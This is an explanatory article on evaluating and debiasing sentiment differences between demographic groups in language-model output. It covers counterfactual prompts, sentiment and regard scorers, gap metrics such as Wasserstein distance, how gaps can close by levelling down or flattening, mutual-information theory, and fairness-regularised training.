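# Whether debiasing lowers measured bias in generated text without costing sentiment, fluency or emotional range

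## What is measured when generated text is tested for bias

A language model is a program that takes the start of a text and produces a plausible continuation. The tone of the continuation can depend on which group of people the opening mentions, so the model may write more warmly about one nationality, sex or occupation than another. Debiasing is any change to the model, its prompt or the way it picks words that is meant to reduce such differences. Whether a smaller difference is an improvement depends on its cause. The model may now write more kindly about the group it used to describe less favorably, or it may write flatter, vaguer or clumsier prose about everyone, which leaves less room for differences between groups.

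In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continue the words "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, and then did the same for an accountant. Google's commercial sentiment scorer rated each result from 0 to 1 for how negative or positive it was. The baker texts scored higher, and the two sets of scores were 0.13 apart by a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance. The same procedure works for countries and for men's and women's names, where bias matters more.

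### From a prompt to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 44 percent, "the" with 33, "your" with 15 and "that" with 8. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "all", the probability of "the" is 77 percent. Because each pick is random, the same prompt gives a different continuation each time. A single gloomy sentence about an accountant is therefore weak evidence of bias, so studies of this kind sample hundreds or thousands of continuations.

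Researchers can also change the probabilities of words before sampling from them. A low temperature shifts probability towards words that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to p. These settings strongly affect bias scores. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) changed only the k in top-k sampling, and the share of GPT-2's texts that portrayed Asian people negatively ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 percent. Comparing a debiased model with its base model (the same model before debiasing) is therefore meaningful only if both are sampled in the same way.

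The baker and accountant sentences are counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for the word naming the group. Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for each kind of group and filled them with 29 occupations, ten countries or 34 first names. Occupations alone give 290 prompts and, at 1,000 samples each, 290,000 texts per model. Since only one word changes, any difference between the texts must come from that word or from chance. Not every difference is unfair. "Police", "county" and "law" were among the words that most distinguished the texts about sheriffs from those about designers, and a good model should keep such associations. The researchers chose the countries about which their base model wrote most positively or most negatively, so an average gap over countries such as Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland will be larger than the average over all countries.

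*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) instead takes its prompts from the openings of English Wikipedia sentences, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". Its 23,679 prompts cover 43 groups across profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. They are more natural than templates, but they differ in more than the group they mention, so a gap between groups can also reflect what the chosen sentences were about. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the prompts may carry over Wikipedia's own biases.

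Researchers then turn each text into a number, and the oldest way to do this is with a word list. The word list used most in the studies discussed here is VADER, which was built for social media posts (Hutto and Gilbert, *VADER*). Ten people rated over 9,000 candidate words and symbols from −4 to +4, according to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. The program adjusts the ratings of the words in a text by rules for features such as negation and emphasis, adds them up, and scales the total to lie between −1 and +1. In VADER's *Python Code Example*, "The book was good." scores 0.44, "The book was kind of good." scores 0.38, and a sentence saying that something is not smart, handsome or funny scores −0.74.

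Many studies then sort the scores into positive, neutral and negative. VADER's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and −0.5 as the typical cut-offs, which make "The book was good." neutral. The BOLD paper used those cut-offs too, but the 2022 study of sampling settings counted scores of −0.25 and below as negative. The two studies' percentages of negative text are therefore not comparable, even though both used VADER.

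The main alternative is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from sentences labelled by people. Classifiers are usually more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one got 92.7 percent of a standard set of labelled sentences right, against 69.6 percent for a simple count of positive and negative words. They still kept the word count, because a trained classifier may itself be biased, whereas a list of opinion words contains no occupations, countries or personal names. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that sentiment classifiers can mark statements about disabled or poor people as negative when they are not, so part of a measured gap could come from the scorer. To reduce this risk, the BOLD team replaced people's names with "Person", and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", before scoring. That helps, though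 other words in the text can still reveal the group.

A deeper problem with sentiment is that it rates the mood of a text, not how the text portrays anyone. To fix this, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced regard, which measures how positively a text portrays the group it mentions. Their example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but respectful, so it has negative sentiment and positive regard. A sentence in which XYZ is a pimp with a happy friend has positive sentiment and negative regard.

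When people labelled generated sentences for both sentiment and regard, the two sets of labels nearly matched for descriptions of character (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less so for descriptions of jobs (0.70). VADER's sentiment scores agreed even less with the human labels of regard, at 0.69 for character and 0.54 for jobs. A method could therefore equalise the sentiment of sentences about men's and women's work but leave the respect in them unequal. Sheng and colleagues trained their regard classifier on only 212 sentences. It was right a little under 80 percent of the time, but the test set had only 30 sentences, so the standard error is about seven percentage points.

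### The size of the gap

The group gap is the difference between groups in the scores of the text generated about them. The simplest way to compute it is to subtract one group's mean score from another's. The result is easy to read and shows which group does better, but it can miss large differences. Suppose a model's sentences about accountants all score 0.5, while half of those about bakers score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both means are 0.5, so the gap is zero, even though the sentences about accountants are all neutral and those about bakers are all strongly negative or strongly positive.

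The Wasserstein-1 distance catches this. Pick a cut-off, work out what share of each group's texts scores above it, and take the difference between the two shares, ignoring the sign. Then average that difference over every possible cut-off from 0 to 1:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > t) - P(S_B > t) \right| dt$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores of texts about the two groups and $t$ is the cut-off. For the invented bakers and accountants the sum is short:

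| Cut-off between | Accountant texts above it | Baker texts above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The difference is 0.5 over a range of cut-offs 0.8 wide and zero elsewhere, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The difference in means is the same average, but with positive and negative signs kept. Accountants are ahead by 0.5 in the second row and behind by 0.5 in the third, so these differences cancel. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore never smaller than the size of the difference in means, and the two are equal when one group is ahead or level at every cut-off.

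Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that this average over cut-offs equals the smallest average change needed to turn one group's scores into the other's. They studied decisions such as lending, where a system can look fair at one cut-off and unfair at the next. For GPT-2's real bakers and accountants, 0.13 means that the shares of texts scoring above a randomly chosen cut-off differ by 13 percentage points on average. It also means that turning one set of scores into the other requires changing them by at least 0.13 on average.

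Because the distance ignores the sign of differences, random differences no longer cancel, and it comes out above zero even when the model treats both groups exactly alike. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 1,000 texts from the same source will differ by about 0.014 on average, and two samples of 50 by about 0.06. The 0.13 for bakers is well above both figures, but a small gap in a small sample may be only noise.

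Neither measure records how well anyone is treated. A gap can close by levelling down, where the better-treated group gets worse text and the other gains nothing, or by flattening, where everyone's scores move towards one tone. When Dhamala and colleagues raised the temperature in a 2022 study of sampling settings, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard rose from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men. The gap fell from 11 percentage points to under 5. Judged by the gap alone, the change reduced bias, even though negative texts became more common for both groups.

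### Ways of debiasing

Debiasing methods fall into four broad families. Retraining continues the model's training on altered text, for instance with "he" and "she" swapped, or with an added penalty whenever the model responds differently to two counterfactual prompts. Editing internal activations means changing the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, typically by removing the component that carries information about the group. Changing the sampling leaves the network as it is and adjusts the odds of particular words as it generates text. Prompting adds words to the input, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes or, in one approach that *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* describes, a flattering adjective in front of a nationality.

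### What debiasing can cost

A model that ignored occupation would show no gap between its text about bakers and its text about accountants, but it would be a worse model. Researchers therefore also report fluency, relevance and emotional range, and a model can do poorly on one of these without doing poorly on the others.

Fluency is whether the text reads as competent language. The usual proxy is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values are taken as better. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explain perplexity as the effective number of choices the model has at each word. It is 1 if the model is always certain and right, and it equals the size of the vocabulary if every word is equally likely. In the earlier example, the probability of the two words "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the perplexity is one over the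 square root of that, about 1.7.

Studies use perplexity in two ways. One is to run the debiased model over human-written text it has not seen before, which tests whether the model still predicts English well but does not evaluate the text it generates. Huang and colleagues did this, then repeated the test on only the articles that mention the groups in question, because those articles are a small part of the test text and damage there would barely affect the average. The other way is to use a separate model to measure the perplexity of the generated text. This does evaluate the output, but dull writing scores well because a stock phrase repeated five times is very easy to predict, so perplexity can improve while the writing gets worse.

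Relevance is how closely a continuation stays on the prompt's topic. The common method converts the prompt and the continuation into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and computes how similar the vectors' directions are. Huang and colleagues counted a continuation as relevant if this similarity exceeded 0.4, and reported the share that passed. The cut-off is crude. After the baker prompt, a continuation about a cake made from scratch scored 0.402 and passed, while one that began with the friends getting together to bake cookies scored 0.301 and failed, presumably because it went on to describe how the day had gone. The pass rate is useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, but it probably understates how much text is on topic. As a second check, the study measured the share of continuations that mention the group word.

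Emotional range is how widely the sentiment and emotion of the text vary, above all in response to the situation described. The simplest measure is the spread, such as the standard deviation, of sentiment scores or of emotion scores, which rate a text for joy, anger, sadness, fear or disgust. Continuations of a single prompt may vary a good deal by chance, even if the model writes about a funeral in much the same tone as a wedding. To detect that, the prompts have to describe different situations. Prompts like "My friend is a baker, and we" are unsuitable because they don't describe an event.

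Variety of wording is distinct from sentiment, but the two are probably related. Dhamala and colleagues found that, across sampling settings, GPT-2 produced a larger share of texts with negative sentiment or regard when its phrasing was more varied, with correlations above 0.83. A method that only made the model more repetitive could therefore reduce negative texts about every group without making its treatment of the groups more equal.

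## What theory says about closing a gap

Several quite different changes to a model can shrink the gap between two groups' scores by the same amount. Suppose a scorer rates texts from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and a base model's texts average 0.70 when they are about group A and 0.60 when they are about group B. The two sets of scores have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.25, except that B's is shifted down by 0.10. The gap is therefore 0.10, measured either as the difference in means or as the Wasserstein-1 distance.

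### Five changes to one model

Suppose a debiasing method then changes the scores in one of five ways:

| Change | Mean of A | Mean of B | Spread | Gap | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Repair: B rises to A's level | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Levelling down: A falls to B's level | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared shift: both rise by 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
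| Flattening: all scores move towards 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.075 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Constant output: every text scores 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the flattening row, every score's distance from neutral is multiplied by 0.3. A's mean falls from 0.20 above neutral to 0.06 above, and B's falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The gap and the spread both shrink to 0.3 of their original size.

Someone who read only the gap column would conclude that repair, levelling down and constant output all remove the bias completely, and that flattening removes 70 percent of it. Of these four, only repair improves the texts about B. The shared shift does not narrow the gap, although it raises B's mean from 0.60 to 0.70, as repair does. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether one cares about how the model writes about B or about how B compares with A.

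The same problem occurs outside text generation. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call most measures of equality between groups underspecified. For example, a system that must approve the same share of each group can approve everybody, nobody or any share in between. They ran the introductory example of FairLearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, and found that it reached equality partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. A reader cannot tell this from the remaining difference alone. They also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods narrowed the difference in recall (the share of true cases a system finds) by lowering average recall for every group.

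Shared shifts also happen in practice. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, prompted three chat models to take on personalities, such as a very agreeable or a dishonest one, and found that this changed the tone of their texts without consistently bringing the groups closer together. For more than two groups, they define the gap as the average difference between the means of every pair. This is a sensible extension, but it ignores which group is ahead. Three groups with means of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 have an average gap of 0.13, which stays the same if the first and last swap places. On the same measure, flattening in the table would count as a reduction of 0.07.

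Real scores cannot exceed 1, so adding the same amount to every score can shrink the gap by accident. Suppose half of A's texts score 0.45 and half 0.95, while half of B's score 0.35 and half 0.85, which gives the means and spreads of the base model above. Adding 0.10 to every score raises A's higher-scoring texts only to 1.00, so A's mean becomes 0.775 and B's becomes 0.70. The gap falls by a quarter, from 0.10 to 0.075, even though the method only made the texts more positive.

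Sorting scores into categories can be more misleading. The BOLD study counted texts with VADER scores between −0.5 and 0.5 as neutral, which corresponds to 0.25 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the flattening in the table, every score lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so every text about either group counts as neutral. A study that compared percentages of negative text would then find no gap, even though the two groups' scores overlap exactly as much as before.

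Flattening can also pull scores toward a positive value instead of neutral. If every score keeps only 0.3 of its distance from a cheerful 0.9, A's mean rises to 0.84 and B's to 0.81. The gap is then 0.03, both groups appear to get kinder text, and B gains more than A. However, the spread falls from 0.25 to 0.075, which the group means don't show.

### Which figures to report together

A reader can tell the five changes apart with four figures: each group's mean, the spread of scores within a group, the gap, and the gap divided by the spread. The means distinguish repair from levelling down and show any shared shift. The spread shows flattening and constant output. Most people want to compare the last two figures, which readers can calculate from the first two if the gap is a difference in means. A Wasserstein-1 gap needs separate reporting because readers can't calculate it from means and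 spreads.

Dividing the gap by the spread expresses it relative to the ordinary variation between texts. The base model's gap is 0.4 standard deviations, and it is still 0.4 after flattening, so the raw gap shrank only because the spread did. If the ratio falls while the spread stays the same, the two groups' means have moved closer together.

But added noise also lowers the ratio. Suppose a method makes the model erratic, so that each score changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25. Variances add, so the spread becomes √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35 (ignoring the ends of the scale). The ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.28, though the means haven't changed. A less accurate scorer would have much the same effect, even if the model's texts didn't change.

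The opposite error is possible too. If the spread halves to 0.125 because the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, and the means stay the same, the ratio doubles to 0.8. When output is nearly constant, the ratio becomes almost meaningless. Means of 0.501 and 0.500 with a spread of 0.001 give a ratio of 1, which is two and a half times the base model's, even though no reader could notice the difference. So the ratio is only useful alongside the means and spread used to calculate it.

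*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which measures how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of a question, deals with a close parallel to constant output. A model that answers a question wrongly under every wording appears very stable, because its accuracy on that question never varies. The paper therefore measures variation only on questions that the model gets right under at least one wording. The equivalent for bias would be to give credit for a small gap only if the model can still write both happy and sad text.

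### Range that responds to the situation

Even the spread can be deceptive, because it mixes a model's response to the situation, such as a funeral or a wedding, with chance variation between texts. The law of total variance separates the two. With $S$ for a text's score and $X$ for the situation in the prompt,

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[S \mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid X)\big]$$

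The first term is the variance of the situations' average scores, and the second is the average variance among texts about the same situation. Here is how that could look for group A, with half the prompts about funerals and half about weddings:

| Model | Funeral mean | Wedding mean | Spread between situations | Spread within a situation | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
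| Tone unrelated to situation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flattened towards neutral | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Flattened towards 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.075 |

The squares of the two middle spreads add up to the square of the total: 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.25². The first two models have the same mean and total spread, and would look identical on all four figures recommended above, but one of them writes about funerals and weddings in the same tone. A debiasing method could therefore destroy a model's response to events without any loss of range showing in those figures. The spread between situations would reveal this. The spread itself is needed rather than its share of the total variance, because flattening shrinks both parts in proportion and leaves that share at 64 percent.

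*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same formula to test scores, splitting their variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's varying answers to the same question. Both parts are noise in those tests, but when measuring emotional range, the variation between situations is the quantity of interest and only the variation within a situation is noise.

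Researchers need several texts per situation to estimate how much a model's tone varies with the situation, because a single text cannot separate that variation from chance. Even with five texts per situation, a model whose tone has nothing to do with the situation would produce situation averages with a standard deviation of about 0.11 (the standard deviation of individual texts, 0.25, divided by √5), which could be mistaken for a modest response to events. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce.

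The amount of variation due to chance depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in the quality of creative output to the prompt and 11 percent to repeated sampling from the same model. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounts for 4 percent and repeated sampling for 34 percent. Sentiment may not behave like either, but these figures are a good reason not to judge a model's range from single texts.

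Splitting the variance also shows why counterfactual prompts are useful. If researchers compare 100 texts about A with 100 texts about B that describe different situations, the standard error of the gap in the example is about 0.035. If both sets describe the same 100 situations, the differences between situations, such as funerals and weddings, cancel and the standard error falls to 0.021. Generating more texts per situation reduces it further. In Wang's example of 164 programming tasks, comparing two models on the same tasks and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

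### Bias as mutual information

A more general theory treats bias as a statistical dependence between two properties of a text: its tone, $g$, and the group it mentions, $a$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, measure this dependence as mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about one property falls, on average, when one learns the other:

$$I(g;a) = \sum_{g,a} P(g,a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(g,a)}{P(g)\,P(a)}$$

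The mutual information between tone and group is zero exactly when the two are independent, meaning each tone is equally common in texts about every group. Suppose half of a model's texts are about group A and half about group B, and 70 percent of the texts about A and 60 percent of those about B are positive. The mutual information between group and whether a text is positive is then about 0.008 bits. The maximum is one bit, so even a ten-point gap is small on this scale.

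Mutual information has an advantage over the plain gap because it doesn't change when every score moves part of the way to neutral, since one could reverse the move and recover the original scores. Partial flattening therefore doesn't lower it, as long as the scores stay on a fine scale and nobody sorts them into categories. But giving every text the same tone fully solves the problem as stated, because knowing the group then gives no information about the tone, and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the model only ever mentions one group or treats everybody as belonging to no group.

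Liu and colleagues point out that many existing methods come close to doing this. One earlier approach steers a model towards positive text whatever group is mentioned, and another tries to remove all information about gender as the model writes. They call such requirements "constant constraints" and argue that they cause the loss of fluency that often accompanies debiasing.

An earlier method, described by Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023) in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, also used mutual information. They trained GPT-2 to make the gender in a sentence independent of the sentence's meaning. They warn of a different problem, that a model trained on this goal alone may write "She is known for his way of being a doctor". Mixing pronouns evenly reduces the dependence, and the objective doesn't require the sentence to make sense.

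Wang and colleagues therefore added two further goals. The model had to keep predicting ordinary sentences that mention neither gender, and to keep the base model's probabilities for gendered words once a sentence had mentioned a gender. When they extended the second goal to the whole vocabulary, some of the bias returned, since the base model's probabilities for words like "nurse" and "doctor" were already biased. Because they trained for fluency separately, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 29.4 to 31.4 with both goals in place.

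### A weaker condition that still removes bias

The main theoretical result in *LIDAO* is that constant constraints are stricter than they need to be. Write a text as a series of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Theorem 2.1 requires that at every step after the first, at least one of these two conditions holds:

$$I(g; x_t \mid x_{<t}) = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad I(a; x_t \mid x_{<t}) = 0$$

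In other words, given the tokens before it, each new token can carry information about the finished text's tone or its group, but not both. If every token meets this condition, $I(g;a) = 0$ and the text as a whole is free of bias in the sense defined above. The model can still write very sad texts and can still mention women. It only has to avoid tokens that change the odds of both at once, such as "widow", which makes a text more likely to be about a woman and to be sad.

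A short proof uses two probabilities, one for a tone, such as positive, and one for a group, such as women. After each token, let $p_t$ be the probability that the finished text will be positive, given the tokens so far, and let $q_t$ be the probability that it will be about a woman. Each probability equals its expected value one token later, so neither changes on average, although a single token may change either one a lot.

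Now consider the product $p_t q_t$. If the next token is uninformative about tone, $p$ stays exactly where it is. Only $q$ can move, and its average change is zero, so the average change in the product is zero too. If the next token is uninformative about the group, the same argument works with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The expected product is therefore the same at every step:

$$P(g,a) = E[p_T\,q_T] = E[p_{T-1}\,q_{T-1}] = \dots = E[p_1\,q_1] = P(g)\,P(a)$$

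The left-hand end holds because a finished text determines both whether it is positive and whether it is about women. Each probability is then 0 or 1, and their product is 1 only for positive texts about women. The right-hand end holds if the first token is always the same, because it then provides no information about tone or group. The same argument applies to every tone and every group, so tone and group are independent.

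For example, suppose a model follows a fixed opening with "she" or "he" with equal probability, and then writes "laughed" with probability 0.6 or "cried" with probability 0.4, whichever pronoun came first. Before the pronoun, the forecast $p$ of "laughed" is 0.6, the forecast $q$ of "she" is 0.5, and their product is 0.30. The product becomes 0.6 after "she" and 0 after "he", so its average is still 0.30, which matches the 30 percent of finished texts in which a woman laughs. Now suppose "laughed" has probability 0.5 after "she" and 0.7 after "he". Both forecasts start at the same values, but the pronoun now changes both of them. The average product falls to 0.25 once the pronoun is written, and a woman laughs in only 25 percent of texts.

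The theorem requires a fixed first token because, without one, its condition can hold after the first word even when tone and gender are completely dependent. If a model writes only "She wept" and "He smiled", equally often, the first word determines the second. The second word therefore adds no information, and the condition holds at every step after the first, but tone still depends completely on gender. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their proof by starting every text with the same special marker and applying the condition from the first real word onwards.

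The published proof wrongly assumes that a token that is uninformative about the group cannot change how closely tone and group depend on each other. Suppose one token is the result of a coin flip, the next names a man or a woman at random, and the text is positive if the coin showed heads and the person is a woman, or if it showed tails and the person is a man. The coin flip alone is uninformative about both tone and group, but once it is known, each determines the other. The theorem still holds. This example doesn't contradict it, because the token that names the person violates the theorem's condition, and the product argument above doesn't need the false assumption.

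The coin example also shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Half of this model's texts about each gender are positive, so there is no bias to remove, even though one token violates the condition.

### How much fluency a closed gap has to cost

The theorem strictly implies only that the most fluent model under the weaker condition is at least as fluent as the best one under the constant constraint, because every model that meets the constraint also meets the condition. Liu and colleagues go further, presenting the theorem as grounds for a method that provably debiases with better fluency. The theorem doesn't quantify any improvement or limit how much debiasing may reduce fluency. It also allows emotional range without requiring it. If a model's texts are all neutral, no token is ever informative about tone, so the model meets the condition at every step.

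To find the smallest possible side effects of closing a gap, the problem has to include a measure of those side effects. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) does this for a broader class of goals. The user specifies averages that the model's texts must meet, for example that half of them mention a female character, and the method looks for the model that meets them while staying as close as possible to the original. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's texts, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text has become. If any model can meet the requirements, there is exactly one closest model. In simple cases, it multiplies each text's original probability by a weight that depends only on the properties in the requirements.

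Applied to the example with 70 and 60 percent positive texts, the theory gives definite numbers. To bring B up to 70 percent, the closest model makes every positive text about B 7/6 as likely as before and every negative one 3/4 as likely. It leaves texts about A alone. If both groups remain equally common, the divergences compare as follows:

| How the gap closes | Positive texts about A | Positive texts about B | Divergence from base model |
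|---|---|---|---|
| B rises to A's level | 70% | 70% | 0.016 bits |
| A falls to B's level | 60% | 60% | 0.016 bits |
| Both meet in between | 65% | 65% | 0.008 bits |
| Every text is positive | 100% | 100% | 0.63 bits |

Making every text positive requires about 40 times as much change as repair, which supports Liu and colleagues' complaint about constant constraints. But the smallest change that closes the gap makes texts about A somewhat worse and texts about B somewhat better, and lowering A all the way takes almost exactly as much change as raising B. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same pattern in systems that make decisions. When such a system must have equal rates and otherwise be as accurate as possible, the best solution usually changes the least certain decisions in both groups, helping one group and harming the other. Closing the gap with as little change as possible therefore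 leads to some levelling down, unless one also specifies the level at which the groups should meet. Khalifa and colleagues' approach allows that, because one can set a target for each group.

Divergence is only a stand-in for fluency, because it penalises any departure from the base model, including an improvement. Researchers use it because a model that strays far from its original often writes badly, and because a model that repeats a few safe sentences has a large divergence. The theory is also hard to apply directly, because it gives weights for whole texts, while a language model needs probabilities for the next token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore had to train a second model to approximate the ideal one.

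### From exact quantities to estimates

LIDAO has a similar problem. Its condition concerns how informative a token is about the finished text, which does not exist yet when the model chooses the token. The program therefore uses proxies. For tone, it uses a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. For gender, it measures how closely a word's vector aligns with a direction derived from a list of gendered words. At each step, it estimates how informative the next token would be about tone and about gender, then slightly adjusts the model to reduce either the smaller estimate or the product of the two. It picks a token from a mixture of the adjusted and original probabilities, then undoes the adjustment.

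The proof above also shows roughly how closely the condition must hold. When it fails at some step, the expected product changes by the average of the movement in $p$ times the movement in $q$. The dependence left at the end is the sum of these changes over all tokens. For a ten-point gap between two equally common groups, that sum is only 0.025, or an average of little more than 0.001 per token in a text of 20 tokens. If the proxies miss errors of this size, and most of the errors have the same sign, a substantial gap can remain even though each token appears nearly harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces bias without eliminating it, and presume that the inexact proxies are the reason.

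### Groups that only the prompt mentions

So far the group has been a property of the generated text. But in tests with counterfactual prompts, the prompt names the group, and the continuation may never mention it. For example, a model could continue "My friend is a baker, and we" with a gloomy story about a rainy weekend that doesn't mention the baker. If a model wrote gloomy stories after every prompt about bakers and happy ones after every prompt about accountants, and never repeated the occupation, the generated texts alone would show no dependence between tone and group.

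The problem of the first token arises again here, because the prompt specifies the group before the model generates anything. Every later token therefore adds no information about the group, and the theorem's condition holds automatically. But the prompt varies, and the tone may depend on it, so the theorem does not rule out the kind of bias that counterfactual prompts measure.

Proposition 3.1 in *LIDAO* accounts for this with an extra term. Write $a(x)$ for the group that the continuation $x$ mentions, and $a(c,x)$ for the group that the prompt $c$ and the continuation mention together. Then

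$$I\big(g(x);\,a(c,x)\big) \;\le\; I\big(g(x);\,a(x)\big) + H\big(a(c,x) \mid a(x)\big)$$

The left side is the bias of interest, how much the tone depends on the group in the prompt. The first term on the right, which the theorem addresses, is the bias visible in the continuation alone. The last term, a conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the prompt's group when one knows only which group the continuation mentions. It is zero if every continuation makes the prompt's group clear.

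Otherwise the bound quickly becomes useless. If two groups are equally common and the continuations never mention either, the extra term is 1 bit. The mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit in that case, so the inequality rules out nothing. If half of the continuations name the right group and the rest name none, the term is 0.5 bits, about 60 times the 0.008 bits of the ten-point gap. More than 99 percent of continuations would have to name the group to reduce the term to 0.008 bits.

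Liu and colleagues respond with an extended version of their method that makes the continuation more likely to mention the group again. They instruct the same model to mention the gender in the prompt as often as possible, take the probabilities of gendered words from that run, and use LIDAO for the other words. This reduces the extra term, but not by any guaranteed amount. It also makes the model more likely to mention gender where it would otherwise have changed the subject, a drawback that the inequality does not include.

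## Training a model to give groups the same sentiment

One way to debias a model is to continue its training with a penalty for treating groups differently. A number called λ (lambda) sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the ordinary goal of predicting text. Researchers can train copies of a model with different values of λ to see how much fluency or relevance the model loses as the gap between groups shrinks.

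Two studies did this for gender in 2019, using LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Both measured how unevenly other words occurred near male and female words in the generated text, but neither scored sentiment.

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised the model for storing information about gender in its vectors for ordinary words. In a model trained on news articles, the average imbalance fell from 0.51 with no penalty to 0.34 with a penalty weight (λ) of 0.5. At λ = 1 it was 0.62, worse than with no penalty. Perplexity was then only 2 percent higher than the base model's, so someone checking perplexity alone could easily have missed the failure.

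In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) penalised the model whenever it gave different probabilities to the two words in pairs such as "he" and "she". With the penalty's weight, λ, set to 1, the imbalance fell from 0.53 to 0.22 and perplexity rose from 117.8 to 121.0. Doubling λ raised perplexity to 123.2 and didn't reduce the imbalance further. Training on text with the gendered words swapped lowered the imbalance to 0.21 with almost no change in perplexity. The penalty also applies even after a text has named a woman, when "she" ought to be more likely than "he". Qian and colleagues suggest a version that takes context into account as future work.

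Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, applied the same idea to sentiment later that year and also measured relevance. Their models were tiny by today's standards and could only continue a text, not follow instructions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how biased current models are, but they are one of the clearest records of what a model loses as debiasing gets stronger.

### The three training steps

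The model first learns to predict the next token, as in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained two models with the Transformer-XL design, which can carry over information from earlier parts of a long text. One had 2.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on WMT-19, a collection of 14.6 million English news articles. The other had 257 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 28,500 Wikipedia articles.

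In the second step, a small classifier learns to predict a sentence's sentiment from the language model's internal activations, using labels from Google's sentiment scorer. The classifier was right more than 98 percent of the time, but the researchers had kept only sentences with clearly positive or negative scores, which are easier to classify than ordinary text.

The third step is the debiasing itself. When a training text mentions a group, say a baker, the program makes a copy in which a randomly chosen alternative, such as "accountant", replaces that word. It runs both versions through the model up to that word and compares the activations. The model then trains on the sum of two losses:

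$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the original text badly, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$ increases with the difference between the two sets of activations. Generating many continuations of both versions and comparing their sentiment directly would be ideal, but doing that throughout training would take far too much computation. The activations are a reasonable substitute because they determine the probabilities of everything the model writes next.

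For the news model, this step used about 0.6 percent as many training sequences as the first step and a tenth of the original learning rate.

### Equal activations or equal sentiment

Huang and colleagues tried two versions of the fairness loss. Embedding regularisation compares the activations, averaged over the last two layers, and penalises any difference in their direction. Sentiment regularisation first passes the activations through the small classifier and penalises only differences in its output.

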